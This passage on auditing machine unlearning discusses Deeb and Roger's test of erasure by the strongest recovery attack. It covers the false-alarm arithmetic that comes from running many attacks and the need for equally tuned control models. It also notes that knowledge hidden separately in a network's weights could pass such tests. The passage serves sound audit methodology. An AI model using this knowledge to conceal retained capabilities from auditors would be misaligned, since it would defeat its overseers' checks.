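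Deeb and Roger judge an unlearning method by the strongest attack against it, and a developer who claims to have removed a concept should expect the same test. But the more attacks an auditor tries, the more likely one is to succeed on a model with nothing to recover. Ten independent attacks, each with a false-positive rate of 5 percent, would produce at least one false alarm on about 40 percent of models never trained on the concept. The auditor therefore has to run the whole set of attacks on the control models too, with as much tuning as for the erased model.

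Deeb and Roger acknowledge that even their test can miss hidden knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts would not expose the others. Similarly, an edit that hid Van Gogh's brushwork separately from his face could pass the self-portrait test while both remained in the weights.
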